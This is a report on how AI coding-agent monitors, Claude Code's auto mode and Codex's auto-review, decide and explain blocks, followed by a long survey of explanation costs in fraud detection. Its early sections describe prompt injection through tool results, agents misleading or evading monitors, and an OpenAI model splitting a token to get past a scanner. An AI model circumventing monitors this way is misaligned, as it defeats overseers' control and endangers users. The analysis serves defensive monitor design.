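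Anthropic has changed its system as well. The published error rates come from a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers can also check an action as part of the model request that produces it. This should save time, because a separate check sends part of the record over the network again and waits for a reply.

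Codex does not run an action if its review times out, but it tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe. Claude Code also denies an action if the server returns no verdict.

### What the reviewer can read

The two reviewers work from different evidence. The entries for auto mode describe the classifier requests that Claude Code sends itself.

| Material | Auto mode | Auto-review |
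|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Results of tool calls | No | Relevant ones |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent trying to delete a folder might write that the user had already approved the deletion, or that the folder was its own. The agent might be confidently mistaken rather than lying, but the claim could mislead the classifier just as easily. Without the agent's messages, the classifier has to look for approval in what the user wrote.

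It withholds tool results from the classifier for a different reason: planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address. The classifier never reads the page, so the page cannot influence it directly. The classifier sees only that the agent is about to send passwords to an outside address and that the user never asked for this.

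Anthropic also tested adding the agent's messages and the tool results, which made the classifier worse at catching overreach, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read and included the agent's own framing. When shown only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The test supports Anthropic's choice for its own classifier and prompt. It does not separate the effect of the agent's messages from that of the tool results, so a classifier that read only one of them might do better.

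The missing material can make legitimate actions look suspicious. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Codex's reviewer can read the list, and it can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. Reading this material also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

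Claude Code now recovers some of the lost context by collecting facts itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a push would send code to a public or private repository. The classifier gets these facts without relying on the agent's description or reading a whole web page. This works only for questions the developers anticipated, and each lookup takes some time.

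Delegating work to a helper agent, or subagent, raises a similar problem. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so every task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. When the subagent finishes, auto mode reviews its actions again and adds a warning to the subagent's report if something looks wrong.

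Neither reviewer would reliably catch an agent that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues point out that such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning separately, which can reveal a bad intention behind an ordinary-looking command. A check on actions can catch a dangerous command even when the reasoning looks innocent.

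### Reasons for the blocked agent

Both systems return a denial to the agent as the result of its tool call. Codex adds the reviewer's rationale and an instruction to find a safer way and not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround.

When the agent finds an acceptable solution after a denial, as it does more than half the time at OpenAI, the user avoids an interruption. Trębacz and colleagues did not compare these denials, which include a reason, with denials that gave none, so some of the success may come from the instruction to find a safer way or from the agent working out the problem for itself.

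A specific reason for a denial can help an agent correct its command. In auto mode, the classifier blocks deletion of a folder and its contents if the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value is missing from the record. An agent told that the classifier can't determine which folder would be deleted can clear the block in one step by writing out the actual path. If told only that the command was too dangerous, it may try a different deletion command with the same variable and be denied again.

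Auto mode's reasons for denying an action have become shorter since launch. In most sessions the agent now receives the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", instead of a written explanation. A name takes almost no time to write and is probably enough when the whole action is unacceptable. It seems less useful when the user approved part of the action, because the agent also needs to know which part was not approved. Testing both forms on the same denials would show whether the longer explanation is worth the delay.

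The two systems also differ in how often they give reasons. Codex's reviewer returns a rationale with every decision, so in OpenAI's illustration 713 of the 720 rationales would accompany approvals, for which the agent doesn't need a reason. Those rationales could still help someone investigate an incident later. Auto mode's filter clears most actions with one token and no reason, so it delays the agent less but leaves an investigator less information.

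A precise reason can also help an agent get around the rule. After a scanner blocked an authentication token, OpenAI's long-running model needed very little information to find a workaround, which was to split the token in two. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer. Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, and auto mode starts asking the user again after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

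When a program runs Claude Code with no user present, there may be nobody to ask. Auto mode originally ended the run when it reached either limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. A few false alarms therefore no longer end an overnight task, but a misbehaving agent also gets more attempts to find a command that the classifier will accept.

### The record since launch

The companies ran or commissioned all of these measurements. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as an optional research preview for Team customers. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and it has since become the default for interactive terminal sessions on nearly all accounts. Anthropic based the change partly on its study of 1,053 testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

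Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

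This comparison is weaker than it looks, because users choose the mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when working on production systems to check each tool call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can cause serious harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be slightly more common per session in auto mode.

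Gusto found at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. Mistaken denials alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. To judge whether the classifier is useful, Gusto would need to know how many of the denials were correct.

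The best evidence of improvement comes from a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some that the classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and the rules for handling data. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

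Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include attacks Anthropic had studied, so the unseen attacks are a fairer test. If the classifier had initially missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the changes would reduce that to just under 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. The result suggests that the earlier classifier had too little context, and that Anthropic could supply more without letting the agent argue its own case.

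Outside testers have got past both companies' reviewers, and neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

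## What it costs to compute an explanation

Codex's reviewer writes a reason with every verdict, which takes time. A monitor that outputs only a score avoids that delay, but explaining the score can take thousands of times longer than computing it. Banks have dealt with this problem for years, because their fraud models score a payment in milliseconds and an investigator, customer or auditor may later ask for the reason behind the score.

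### Dividing a score among its inputs

A fraud model turns facts about a payment, called features, into a score. A feature attribution divides the score among the features. The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way for players to divide their joint winnings, and explanation methods treat the features as the players.

Suppose a model scores payments for fraud using two features, the amount and the country. An average payment scores 2%. A particular payment scores 10% with only the amount, 6% with only the country, and 40% with both. Each feature's contribution depends on which is added first, so the Shapley value averages that contribution over both orders.

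| Order | Points added by the amount | Points added by the country |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, then country | 10 − 2 = 8 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Country, then amount | 40 − 6 = 34 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 21 | 17 |

The two values add up to 38 points, which is exactly the gap between this payment's score and the average. For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

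The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those features are available. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half.

The exact calculation requires v for every possible set of features. Each feature is either in a set or out of it, so d features form 2^d sets. Two features require 4 values of v, but 24 features require about 16.8 million, which would take 4.7 hours at a millisecond each.

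Even that estimate is too low, because most models cannot score a payment that has no amount. The software fills in amounts from other payments, called the background dataset, and averages the resulting scores. With 600 background payments, the computation grows about 600-fold.

### Sampling and local approximation

KernelSHAP avoids most of this work by scoring only a sample of the sets. It then fits a linear formula with one term for each feature, weighting the sets so that the terms would equal the Shapley values if the sample included every set. A larger sample gives a better estimate but takes longer to score.

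LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple linear model instead of computing Shapley values. It makes many altered copies of the payment, collects the original model's scores for them, and fits the linear model to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original payment. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. If the linear model fits badly, the explanation has low fidelity, because it describes the linear model better than the model that made the decision.

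In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) measured how many seconds both approaches took to explain one transaction. They used 24 features from IEEE-CIS, a public set of card transactions.

| Fraud model | SHAP, 600 background payments | SHAP, 4,000 background payments | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.8 | 26.4 | 4.4 |
| Neural network | 6.3 | 33.8 | 4.4 |
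| Random forest | 22.7 | 221.7 | 4.6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 120.0 | 241.8 | 5.2 |

Gradient boosting builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It was the most accurate of these four models and the slowest to explain.

Psychoula and colleagues also compared the explanations with the weights of the logistic regression, which is simple enough for people to read directly. SHAP matched 8 of the 10 most important features and LIME matched 7, and SHAP's ranking was closer on average. This is weak evidence that SHAP is more accurate, because the comparison used a single transaction and the reference model was poor. Its AUC of 0.533 means it ranked a fraudulent payment above a legitimate one about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A better reason to distrust LIME here is that its approximations often differed widely from the model's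 real scores, which Psychoula and colleagues attribute to the many categorical features in fraud data.

### The shortcut for tree models

A decision tree sends each payment through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, called a leaf, that holds a number. TreeSHAP uses this structure to handle all the feature sets together as it moves down the tree, so it does not have to score each set separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its running time as proportional to

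T · L · D²

for T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D questions. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, describe a bank's fraud model with 87 features and 250 trees of depth 6. Such a tree has at most 64 leaves, so the formula gives 250 × 64 × 36 = 576,000 steps, up to a constant factor. Scoring every set of 87 features would take about 10^26 evaluations.

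TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly, and *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes it as close to the default for fraud models built with XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting. Psychoula and colleagues deliberately tested methods that work on any model, so the two minutes they measured comes from not using the model's tree structure.

Recent timings are much shorter, but they depend heavily on the kind of tree model. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained several models to detect network attacks from 39 traffic features. XGBoost and a random forest both classified 98.4% of cases correctly on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases.

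| | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Time to score one case | 0.3 ms | 14 ms |
| Time to explain one case with TreeSHAP | 3.3 ms | 126 ms |
| Time to explain 5,000 cases together | 1.5 s | 701 s |
| Harmless cases flagged | 0.46% | 0.23% |

The random forest's file was 25 times as large, which suggests it had many more leaves for TreeSHAP to process. The forest also raised half as many false alarms. An organisation that wants fewer false alarms may therefore have to accept slower explanations, and comparing accuracy alone would not reveal this.

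The random forest's explanations were also steadier. When Tolay made input changes too small to alter the verdict, the random forest's five most important features typically stayed the same, while one of XGBoost's five typically changed. Such a change could confuse an investigator comparing two nearly identical cases, though it does not make the explanation wrong.

A large background dataset can make even a tree-specific method slow. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, used the same card data as Psychoula and colleagues, with 397 features and a model of 100 trees of depth 12. With a background of 472,432 transactions, their method explained 118,108 transactions in 104 seconds, or about 0.9 milliseconds each. They estimate that the standard SHAP package would need 97 days, or 71 seconds per transaction, because it compares every transaction with every background transaction.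 Their method summarises the background once for each leaf.

The 0.9 milliseconds is an average for a large batch, and some of the work comes before the first explanation. A bank could not expect to explain a single payment in that time unless it had stored the results of that earlier work.

Another version of TreeSHAP needs no background dataset because it uses counts stored in the trees during training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the two versions give different results whenever features are correlated, as the amount and the type of shop probably are. Two exact explanations of the same payment can therefore differ, so an auditor needs to know which version produced the one on file.

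The shortcut also gets slower as trees get deeper. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that standard TreeSHAP took between 27 and 1,707 milliseconds per case on text-classification models with trees up to 100 questions deep, and that its own method was 15 to 30 times as fast. For neural networks, exact Shapley values are so hard to compute in general that developers rely on approximations. Abolfadl judges that the usual methods for explaining models that analyse networks of accounts are orders of magnitude too slow for a 200-millisecond budget, and instead trains a second model to predict the explanation.

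### When the time limit is fixed

Mestre and colleagues describe a bank system that has 200 milliseconds to gather the features, score a payment and explain the score. They rated five kinds of explanation on how well they served auditors, users and developers, and then asked which ones would fit within that time limit.

| Kind of explanation | Combined rating | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple if-then rules that imitate the whole model | 3.90 | Offline only |
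| TreeSHAP | 3.82 | Under 50 ms |
| Smallest change that would reverse the decision | 3.80 | About 100 ms |
| LIME | 3.56 | About 80 ms |
| Similar past payments | 3.52 | About 60 ms |

The highest-rated method is too slow to use during a payment, so Mestre and colleagues would run it once a week for auditors. They recommend running TreeSHAP on every payment, and finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision only for payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews.

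The principle is sound, but the figures are too uncertain to show which method is best. Mestre and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves, and raising TreeSHAP's auditability rating from 3 to 4 would lift its total to 4.10, above the rules' total. The times they use are typical values, not measurements of this system. They list 80 milliseconds for LIME. Psychoula and colleagues measured 4.4 to 5.2 seconds on real fraud data, which is more than 50 times as long and would put LIME over the limit too.

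### Reasons written by a language model

A language model's explanation is text, so its cost is easier to estimate. The time for a check is roughly

tokens read / reading speed + tokens written / writing speed

Suppose a monitor reads a 2,000-token record at 10,000 tokens a second and writes 300 tokens of reasons at 100 tokens a second. Reading takes 0.2 seconds and writing takes 3 seconds, so writing the reasons causes almost all of the delay. Over 200 actions, it would add ten minutes.

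Safety classifiers that write out their reasons are slower in all of these measurements, but the size of the delay varies. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a classifier that wrote its reasons first took 0.664 seconds per case, compared with 0.067 seconds for a model without reasoning. The paper also cites an earlier test in which unrestricted reasoning added 171% to the delay and a single sentence added 35%. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 0.792 seconds for a classifier that writes its reasons first and 0.057 seconds for its own, which decides first. The largest gap is in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), where a classifier that wrote about 238 tokens took 10.1 seconds and one that returned only a score took 0.07 seconds. The slower classifier wrote only about 24 tokens a second, which explains much of the gap.

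The order of the output matters as much as its length. Each token a language model writes can depend on the ones before it, so reasons written before the verdict can change it, but the agent has to wait for them. If the verdict comes first and the software acts on it immediately, the reasons come too late to change it. In the example above, a monitor that gives its verdict first would do the same amount of computation, but it could release a harmless action after about 0.2 seconds and write its reasons while the agent carries on.

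Putting the reasons first is therefore worth the delay only if it improves the verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested this by training the same 1-billion-parameter model twice on about 127,000 labelled conversations, once with reasons before the verdict and once without. The model scored 81.35 on an accuracy measure with reasons and 81.42 without. Na also used a probe on the activations of a model that reasons first. The probe's average confidence that a case was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasons and at the end, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its verdict before writing them.

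Na's other argument is less convincing. When the model wrote its reasons again from scratch, the majority verdict changed in only 5% of cases, and Na takes this as a sign that the reasons have little effect on the verdict. But we would expect a stable verdict from good reasoning too, just as a person who works through the same sum twice usually gets the same answer.

The comparison of the two trained versions does not have this problem, though it covers small models and fairly short texts. Na expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps, as rules for agents often do. Longer reasoning brought only small gains in the tests on agent records described earlier, so a company should measure the benefit on its own cases before delaying every action for it.

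### Whether the reasons match the decision

TreeSHAP computes its numbers from the same trees that produced the score. A language model's stated reasons are not guaranteed to come from the process that produced its decision, and *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) warns that invented reasons can make a wrong decision look well justified.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked language models to choose between two summaries of a document and explain the choice. They kept the summaries the same but changed the labels attributing each one to a language model or an older program. Misleading labels shifted both the choices and the explanations. A monitor for agents could be vulnerable to a similar cue, such as a claim in a script's comments that the security team had approved the script.

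Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect by making the model first write notes with quotations from the document, then base its scores on those notes alone, without editing them. Writing reasons before the verdict has a clearer purpose under this method, but the method needs three rounds of output, so it suits a slow second check better than a check on every action.

Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict its decisions in related cases. About 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from two small models, were highly misleading, meaning that every predicting model made a wrong prediction after reading them. Written reasons thus seem informative on average, but an auditor should not treat any single one as a record of what caused the verdict.

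A reason can also be true but of little use. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

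Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, including rules for access to computer systems. In cases with several reasons for refusal, about 17,900 explanations gave at least one reason in full, but 37% of these left out something the person needed to change. Stronger models did much better, and asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped every open model that had room to improve.

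A blocked agent may fail again if the monitor doesn't report every rule it broke. Suppose a purchase breaks both a spending limit and a rule about approved suppliers, and the monitor reports only the limit. The agent lowers the amount, and the monitor blocks the order again. The extra attempt might take several seconds, while naming the second rule would take a fraction of a second. When the decision comes from fixed rules, the software can list every broken rule without a language model, which takes almost no time or computation.

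### Explaining only the flagged cases

Selective explanation reduces computation by covering only the cases a monitor flags. The bank in Mestre and colleagues' report handles 4.2 million transactions a day, of which 0.08%, or about 3,360, are fraudulent. The model catches 83% of the fraud, and 71% of its flags are correct, so it flags about 3,930 transactions a day. Explaining only those would cut the number of explanations by a factor of about 1,000.

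Explaining only the flagged transactions matters most when each explanation is slow. At the 120 seconds that Psychoula and colleagues measured, explaining all 4.2 million transactions would keep about 5,800 machines busy all day, while explaining only the flagged ones would need six. At Tolay's 3.3 milliseconds, one machine could explain them all in less than four hours, so a bank with a suitable tree model has little reason to be selective.

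*A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (Ismail and Karaarslan, 2026) proposes explaining only some of the decisions made by a neural network, a type of model that TreeSHAP cannot explain. The system would approve most payments without an explanation and run SHAP on the fewer than 1% that look unusual. Ismail and Karaarslan say this keeps the delay below 50 milliseconds, but they report no measured times, and the limit may apply only to payments that are not explained. Psychoula and colleagues needed 9 seconds to explain one decision by a similar network. A delay that long may be acceptable in Ismail and Karaarslan's system, because a person reviews each flagged payment before the system blocks it, and the review will probably take longer than the explanation.

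Selective explanation leaves missed cases unexplained. At Mestre and colleagues' bank, these would include about 570 fraudulent transactions a day. Explaining borderline cases as well does not help much. When Tolay explained every flagged case and every case with a score between 40% and 60%, this still covered only a small fraction of the missed attacks, because the models had given most of them much lower scores.

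To cover about 95% of the attacks that XGBoost missed, Tolay had to explain every case with an attack score above 0.65%. This saved only 23% of the work on a test in which half the cases were attacks. These figures imply that the policy explained about 53% of the harmless cases, so it would save less than half of the work even if attacks were very rare. It usually takes less computation to store the inputs and model version, and explain a missed attack once someone discovers it.

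Selective explanation also requires a verdict that does not depend on the explanation. If a language model reasons before giving its verdict, it has already written its reasons by the time a case is flagged or cleared, so none of that writing can be skipped. Auto mode avoids this with a one-token filter that decides which actions need reasoning. Codex's reviewer writes a rationale for approvals too, but it could skip most of that writing by giving its verdict first and stopping there when it approves an action.

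## Explanations prepared in advance or supplied after the decision

A company can explain only some decisions to reduce the work, and it can also do the work when nobody is waiting. It can prepare explanations beforehand by training a fast model to predict them or by writing standard texts. It can also save a record of each decision and explain the decision later if someone asks.

### Training a model to predict explanations

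An amortised explanation comes from a second model, called an explainer, that developers train in advance to imitate a slow method. Training it directly on exact Shapley values, which divide a score fairly among the features, would require developers to compute those values for thousands of payments, which is the computation they want to avoid.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained an explainer without any finished explanations. At each training step, the software picks a payment and a random set S of its features, and the explainer predicts a value for every feature. The software then computes

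error = [ v(S) − v(none) − sum of the predicted values for the features in S ]²

Here v(S) is the fraud model's score when only the features in S are available, and v(none) is its score when none are. The software adjusts the explainer slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the step with other payments and feature sets. It also makes the predicted values add up to the gap between the payment's score and the average by dividing any discrepancy equally among the features.

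The payment with two features from the earlier example shows why this works. The amount alone raised the score by 8 points, the country alone by 4, and both together by 38, so the explainer has 38 points to divide. If it gives 30 to the amount and 8 to the country, the errors for the two single-feature sets are

(8 − 30)² + (4 − 8)² = 500

If the explainer gives the Shapley values, 21 and 17, the total error is 169 + 169 = 338, the lowest possible for any division of the 38 points. The error cannot reach zero because the two features reinforce each other, which a simple sum cannot reproduce, but the explainer only has to find the lowest error. Jethani and colleagues proved that the lowest error gives exact Shapley values if the explainer is flexible enough and has enough data, though in practice an explainer only approximates them.

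The tests used four sets of tabular data with 12 to 96 features. On one, from a bank's marketing campaign, sampling methods such as KernelSHAP had to run the original model between 200 and almost 1,000 times per explanation to match the accuracy that the explainer reached in one pass. On the other three, they needed between 200 and 2,000 runs. These counts don't translate directly into time, because one pass through the explainer, a neural network, may take longer than one run of a small tree model.

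Jethani and colleagues also timed the method on two sets of images.

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 minutes | 146 minutes |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 minutes | 0.04 minutes |
| Explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 454 minutes | 1,090 minutes |
| Images needed to recover the training time | about 1,530 | about 135 |

If a monitor flags thousands of cases a day, the time saved on explanations would soon make up for training times like these. But the explainer imitates explanations of one version of the monitor, so developers have to retrain the explainer whenever they update the monitor. Until they do, it will describe how the old version would have decided.

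The accuracy of the explanations was harder to measure on images because computing exact Shapley values would have taken far too long. The researchers instead removed the parts of each image that a method rated most important and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell. It fell most with FastSHAP. When they kept only the most important parts, however, a version of KernelSHAP preserved more accuracy on both sets. Without exact values, these mixed results did not establish which method's explanations were better.

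### Learning from rough explanations

*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains explainers more simply, by ordinary regression on rough explanations that take little time to compute. In the payment example, a rough explanation might add the two features in one randomly chosen order. It would give the amount 8 points half the time and 34 points the other half. Each of these training labels is 13 points off the Shapley value of 21, but their average is 21. An explainer trained to minimise squared error learns the average label for similar payments, so with enough examples it will learn 21.

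The errors have to average out for this to work. If the shortcut always added the amount first, every label would be 8, and the explainer would learn to predict 8. Covert and colleagues show that with unbiased labels

error against the rough labels = error against the true values + noise in the labels

The noise does not depend on what the explainer predicts, so reducing the error against the rough labels also reduces the error against the true values. Noisier labels slow training and may require more examples. If the labels are biased, the explainer learns the wrong values, and more examples cannot correct the error.

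Covert and colleagues found that the method was often about ten times as fast as existing approaches. It worked for Shapley values, LIME, and estimating how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy.

Developers could easily miss a bias. If they tested the explainer that always predicts 8 against new labels produced by the same shortcut, it would get a perfect score. Computing exact explanations for a few hundred cases, however slowly, would reveal the bias.

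### Reason codes and templates

Companies can also prepare explanations without training anything, by using reason codes, which are standard labels attached to rules, or templates, which are standard texts with gaps for the details of a case. For example, under the earlier rule, a manager must approve purchases of €50,000 or more. When an order triggers that rule, the software might fill in two gaps and send the agent this message: "This order for €62,000 from Supplier A needs a manager's approval because it is at or above the €50,000 limit." Filling the gaps takes almost no time and doesn't involve a language model, which could invent a reason.

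This message is complete because the rule tests only the amount and the approval. Prepared text leaves out more when the verdict depends on judgement. For example, the label "Data Exfiltration", which a blocked agent receives in Claude Code's auto mode, does not identify the file or address that caused the block. A template could include both, since the software already has them in the proposed command. It could not easily explain why the monitor classed the transfer as one the user had not agreed to, because that depends on the conversation.

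A template can also produce a false statement when the software uses it for a kind of case its writer did not anticipate. Abolfadl found such an error in KONTOGRAPH, the system that screens simulated bank payments for money laundering and drafts text for the reports that banks send to the authorities. Some of its explanations name the payments that led to an alert, while others name only a general indicator, such as how often an account has sent money. The software used one template for both, so the second kind read "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". This implied that the alert depended on particular payments, when the system had identified none. A check for empty gaps would not have caught the error, because 0 is a value. Abolfadl corrected it by writing a separate text for each kind.

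A template may also be so general that it fits every case. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examines five example records that came with Brandes's own format for documenting decisions. The records covered subjects as different as data labels and software approvals, but contained identical instructions for challenging a decision. They passed every automatic check, although a person who wanted to object would have learned very little from them.

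### KONTOGRAPH's fast explainer

KONTOGRAPH also has a trained explainer, and Abolfadl's tests of it show that speed is easier to measure than fidelity. The system has 200 milliseconds to retrieve a payment's features, score the payment and explain any alert. Abolfadl tested it on about 1.56 million simulated payments.

The slow explainer, called the teacher, finds which earlier payments mattered to an alert by changing the network of payments around it and measuring how the score responds. It took a median of 575.6 milliseconds, almost three times the latency budget. The student, which is trained to imitate the teacher, took 2.38 milliseconds, about 240 times as fast.

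Abolfadl then compared the student's explanations with the teacher's on 57 payments, using two measures. The first was the overlap between their lists of the five most important earlier payments:

overlap = payments on both lists / payments on at least one list

The average was 0.904, where 1 means identical lists. The second measure, the correlation between the two rankings, was −0.038 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would normally mean that the student's order was unrelated to the teacher's.

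Neither result is strong evidence about the student, because the median case had only one earlier payment to explain. With one candidate, both lists contain the same payment and the overlap is 1, even if the student has learned nothing. Ranking a single payment is also meaningless, and the software recorded the correlation as 0 in those cases. Abolfadl reports the test as a null result and warns against quoting either figure as evidence about fidelity.

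Candidates were scarce because the monitor gave its highest scores to payments to new recipients, who had almost no payment history. Abolfadl proposes grouping the cases by their number of candidates and reporting fidelity for each group. With ten candidates, two lists of five chosen at random would have an average overlap of about 0.35, so an overlap of 0.9 would be good evidence that the student had learned something. It would still show only that the student's explanations matched the teacher's, which could themselves be wrong.

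The speed figures have a smaller gap. In a separate test of the whole system on 2,000 payments, the p99 for the explanation step was 1.87 milliseconds. But the system explained only the 98 payments that caused an alert, and the other 1,902 took no time at this step. The slowest 1% of all payments is 20 payments, or about a fifth of those explained, so 1.87 milliseconds is closer to an 80th percentile for explained payments. The test also used a simpler tree model, because Abolfadl had not deployed the model that analyses networks of accounts. No one has timed that model together with its explainer, though the two may well fit the budget.

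Developers can measure an explainer's speed by timing it on almost any case. To measure its fidelity, they need a reference they trust and cases where a bad explainer would give a different answer from a good one.

### Saving a decision to explain it later

If no one needs the explanation immediately, the company can save the information needed to write it later. For example, a monitor might block a refund proposed by an agent, and the customer might complain three weeks later.

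| What to save | What may have changed after three weeks |
|---|---|
| The inputs, exactly as the monitor received them | The customer's account history |
| The model version, prompt and settings | The company or its supplier may have replaced the model |
| The score and the threshold | The company may have moved the threshold |
| The rule, in its wording on that day | Someone may have edited the rule |
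| The verdict, the time, and who or what gave it | A person may have overruled the monitor |
| Any explanation shown, and who saw it | Staff may now give a different reason |

Saving all this takes little time or space. An agent's record of 2,000 tokens is roughly 8 kilobytes of text, so a million checks would fill about 8 gigabytes. But the company must protect the records, because they may contain passwords and personal details. For every decision, KONTOGRAPH logs the versions of the model and the software, an identifier for the set of features, the time each stage took and the explanation shown. Each log entry also includes a code computed from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match, and an auditor can find the first entry that can't be trusted.

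Without the original inputs, an investigator would have to recalculate them, and the result may differ. For example, the feature "payments in the past 30 days" will change if the database receives some payments late. The software that reads the history may also differ from the software that ran during the payment. Abolfadl's automated tests found three errors in KONTOGRAPH's calculations that code reviewers had missed. In one, the software counted one earlier payment for an account that had none.

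Even a copy of the same model can produce different alerts. Abolfadl converted KONTOGRAPH's tree model to ONNX, a format that many programs can run, and compared the two versions on 303,129 payments. The scores differed by less than one ten-millionth on average, but the alert threshold was only about 0.0004, and rounding moved some scores across it. The number of alerts rose 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232, so an auditor who used the converted copy would find 774 alerts that the original never raised. Abolfadl kept the original in service for this reason.

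Fixed rules and tree models are well suited to later explanation. Given the same inputs, model and background dataset (if the explanation method needs one), the software can produce the same explanation later as it would have at the time of the decision.

Language models are much less suitable for explanation after the decision. If a monitor returned only "block", the company can save the monitor's input but not its reasons, because it produced none. Someone could ask the model for its reasons three weeks later, but the answer would be new text that played no part in the decision. The model may also have changed by then, and a log that contains only a name such as "codex-auto-review" would not identify the version that made the decision.

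Courts are similarly suspicious of reasons supplied later. Brandes cites a rule in American administrative law under which judges assess a government agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those reasons but may not add new ones. Brandes therefore wants the decision-maker to write the record when issuing the decision, and proposes an automatic check that rejects records made more than 24 hours afterwards.

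Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and a reader with only the record and its sources can explain the decision, see what it does and does not cover, work through it again, and challenge it. Automatic checks establish very little of this. The format Brandes designed accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were empty. Stricter checks caught the empty fields but accepted a false record in which Brandes had changed a dissenting vote to agreement.

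KONTOGRAPH's chain of codes would not detect that kind of falsehood either, because it protects entries only after the software has written them. An auditor needs a second record from someone the decision-maker does not control. For an agent's actions, the bank that received a payment or the service that hosts the code may have such a record.

### When the law requires an explanation

Three European Union laws give people a right to reasons for decisions, on different timetables. They probably don't apply when a monitor blocks a coding agent's shell command, because that usually isn't a decision about a person. They are more relevant when a monitor removes someone's post or refuses someone a service.

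| Law | Who must explain | When | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A company that hosts users' content | No later than the day it restricts the content or account | The facts, the rule, any use of automation, and how to appeal |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Normally within a month of a request | The logic of a fully automated decision with serious effects |
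| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk AI system | On request, with no fixed deadline | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives them access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", though for years it was unclear how much information that meant.

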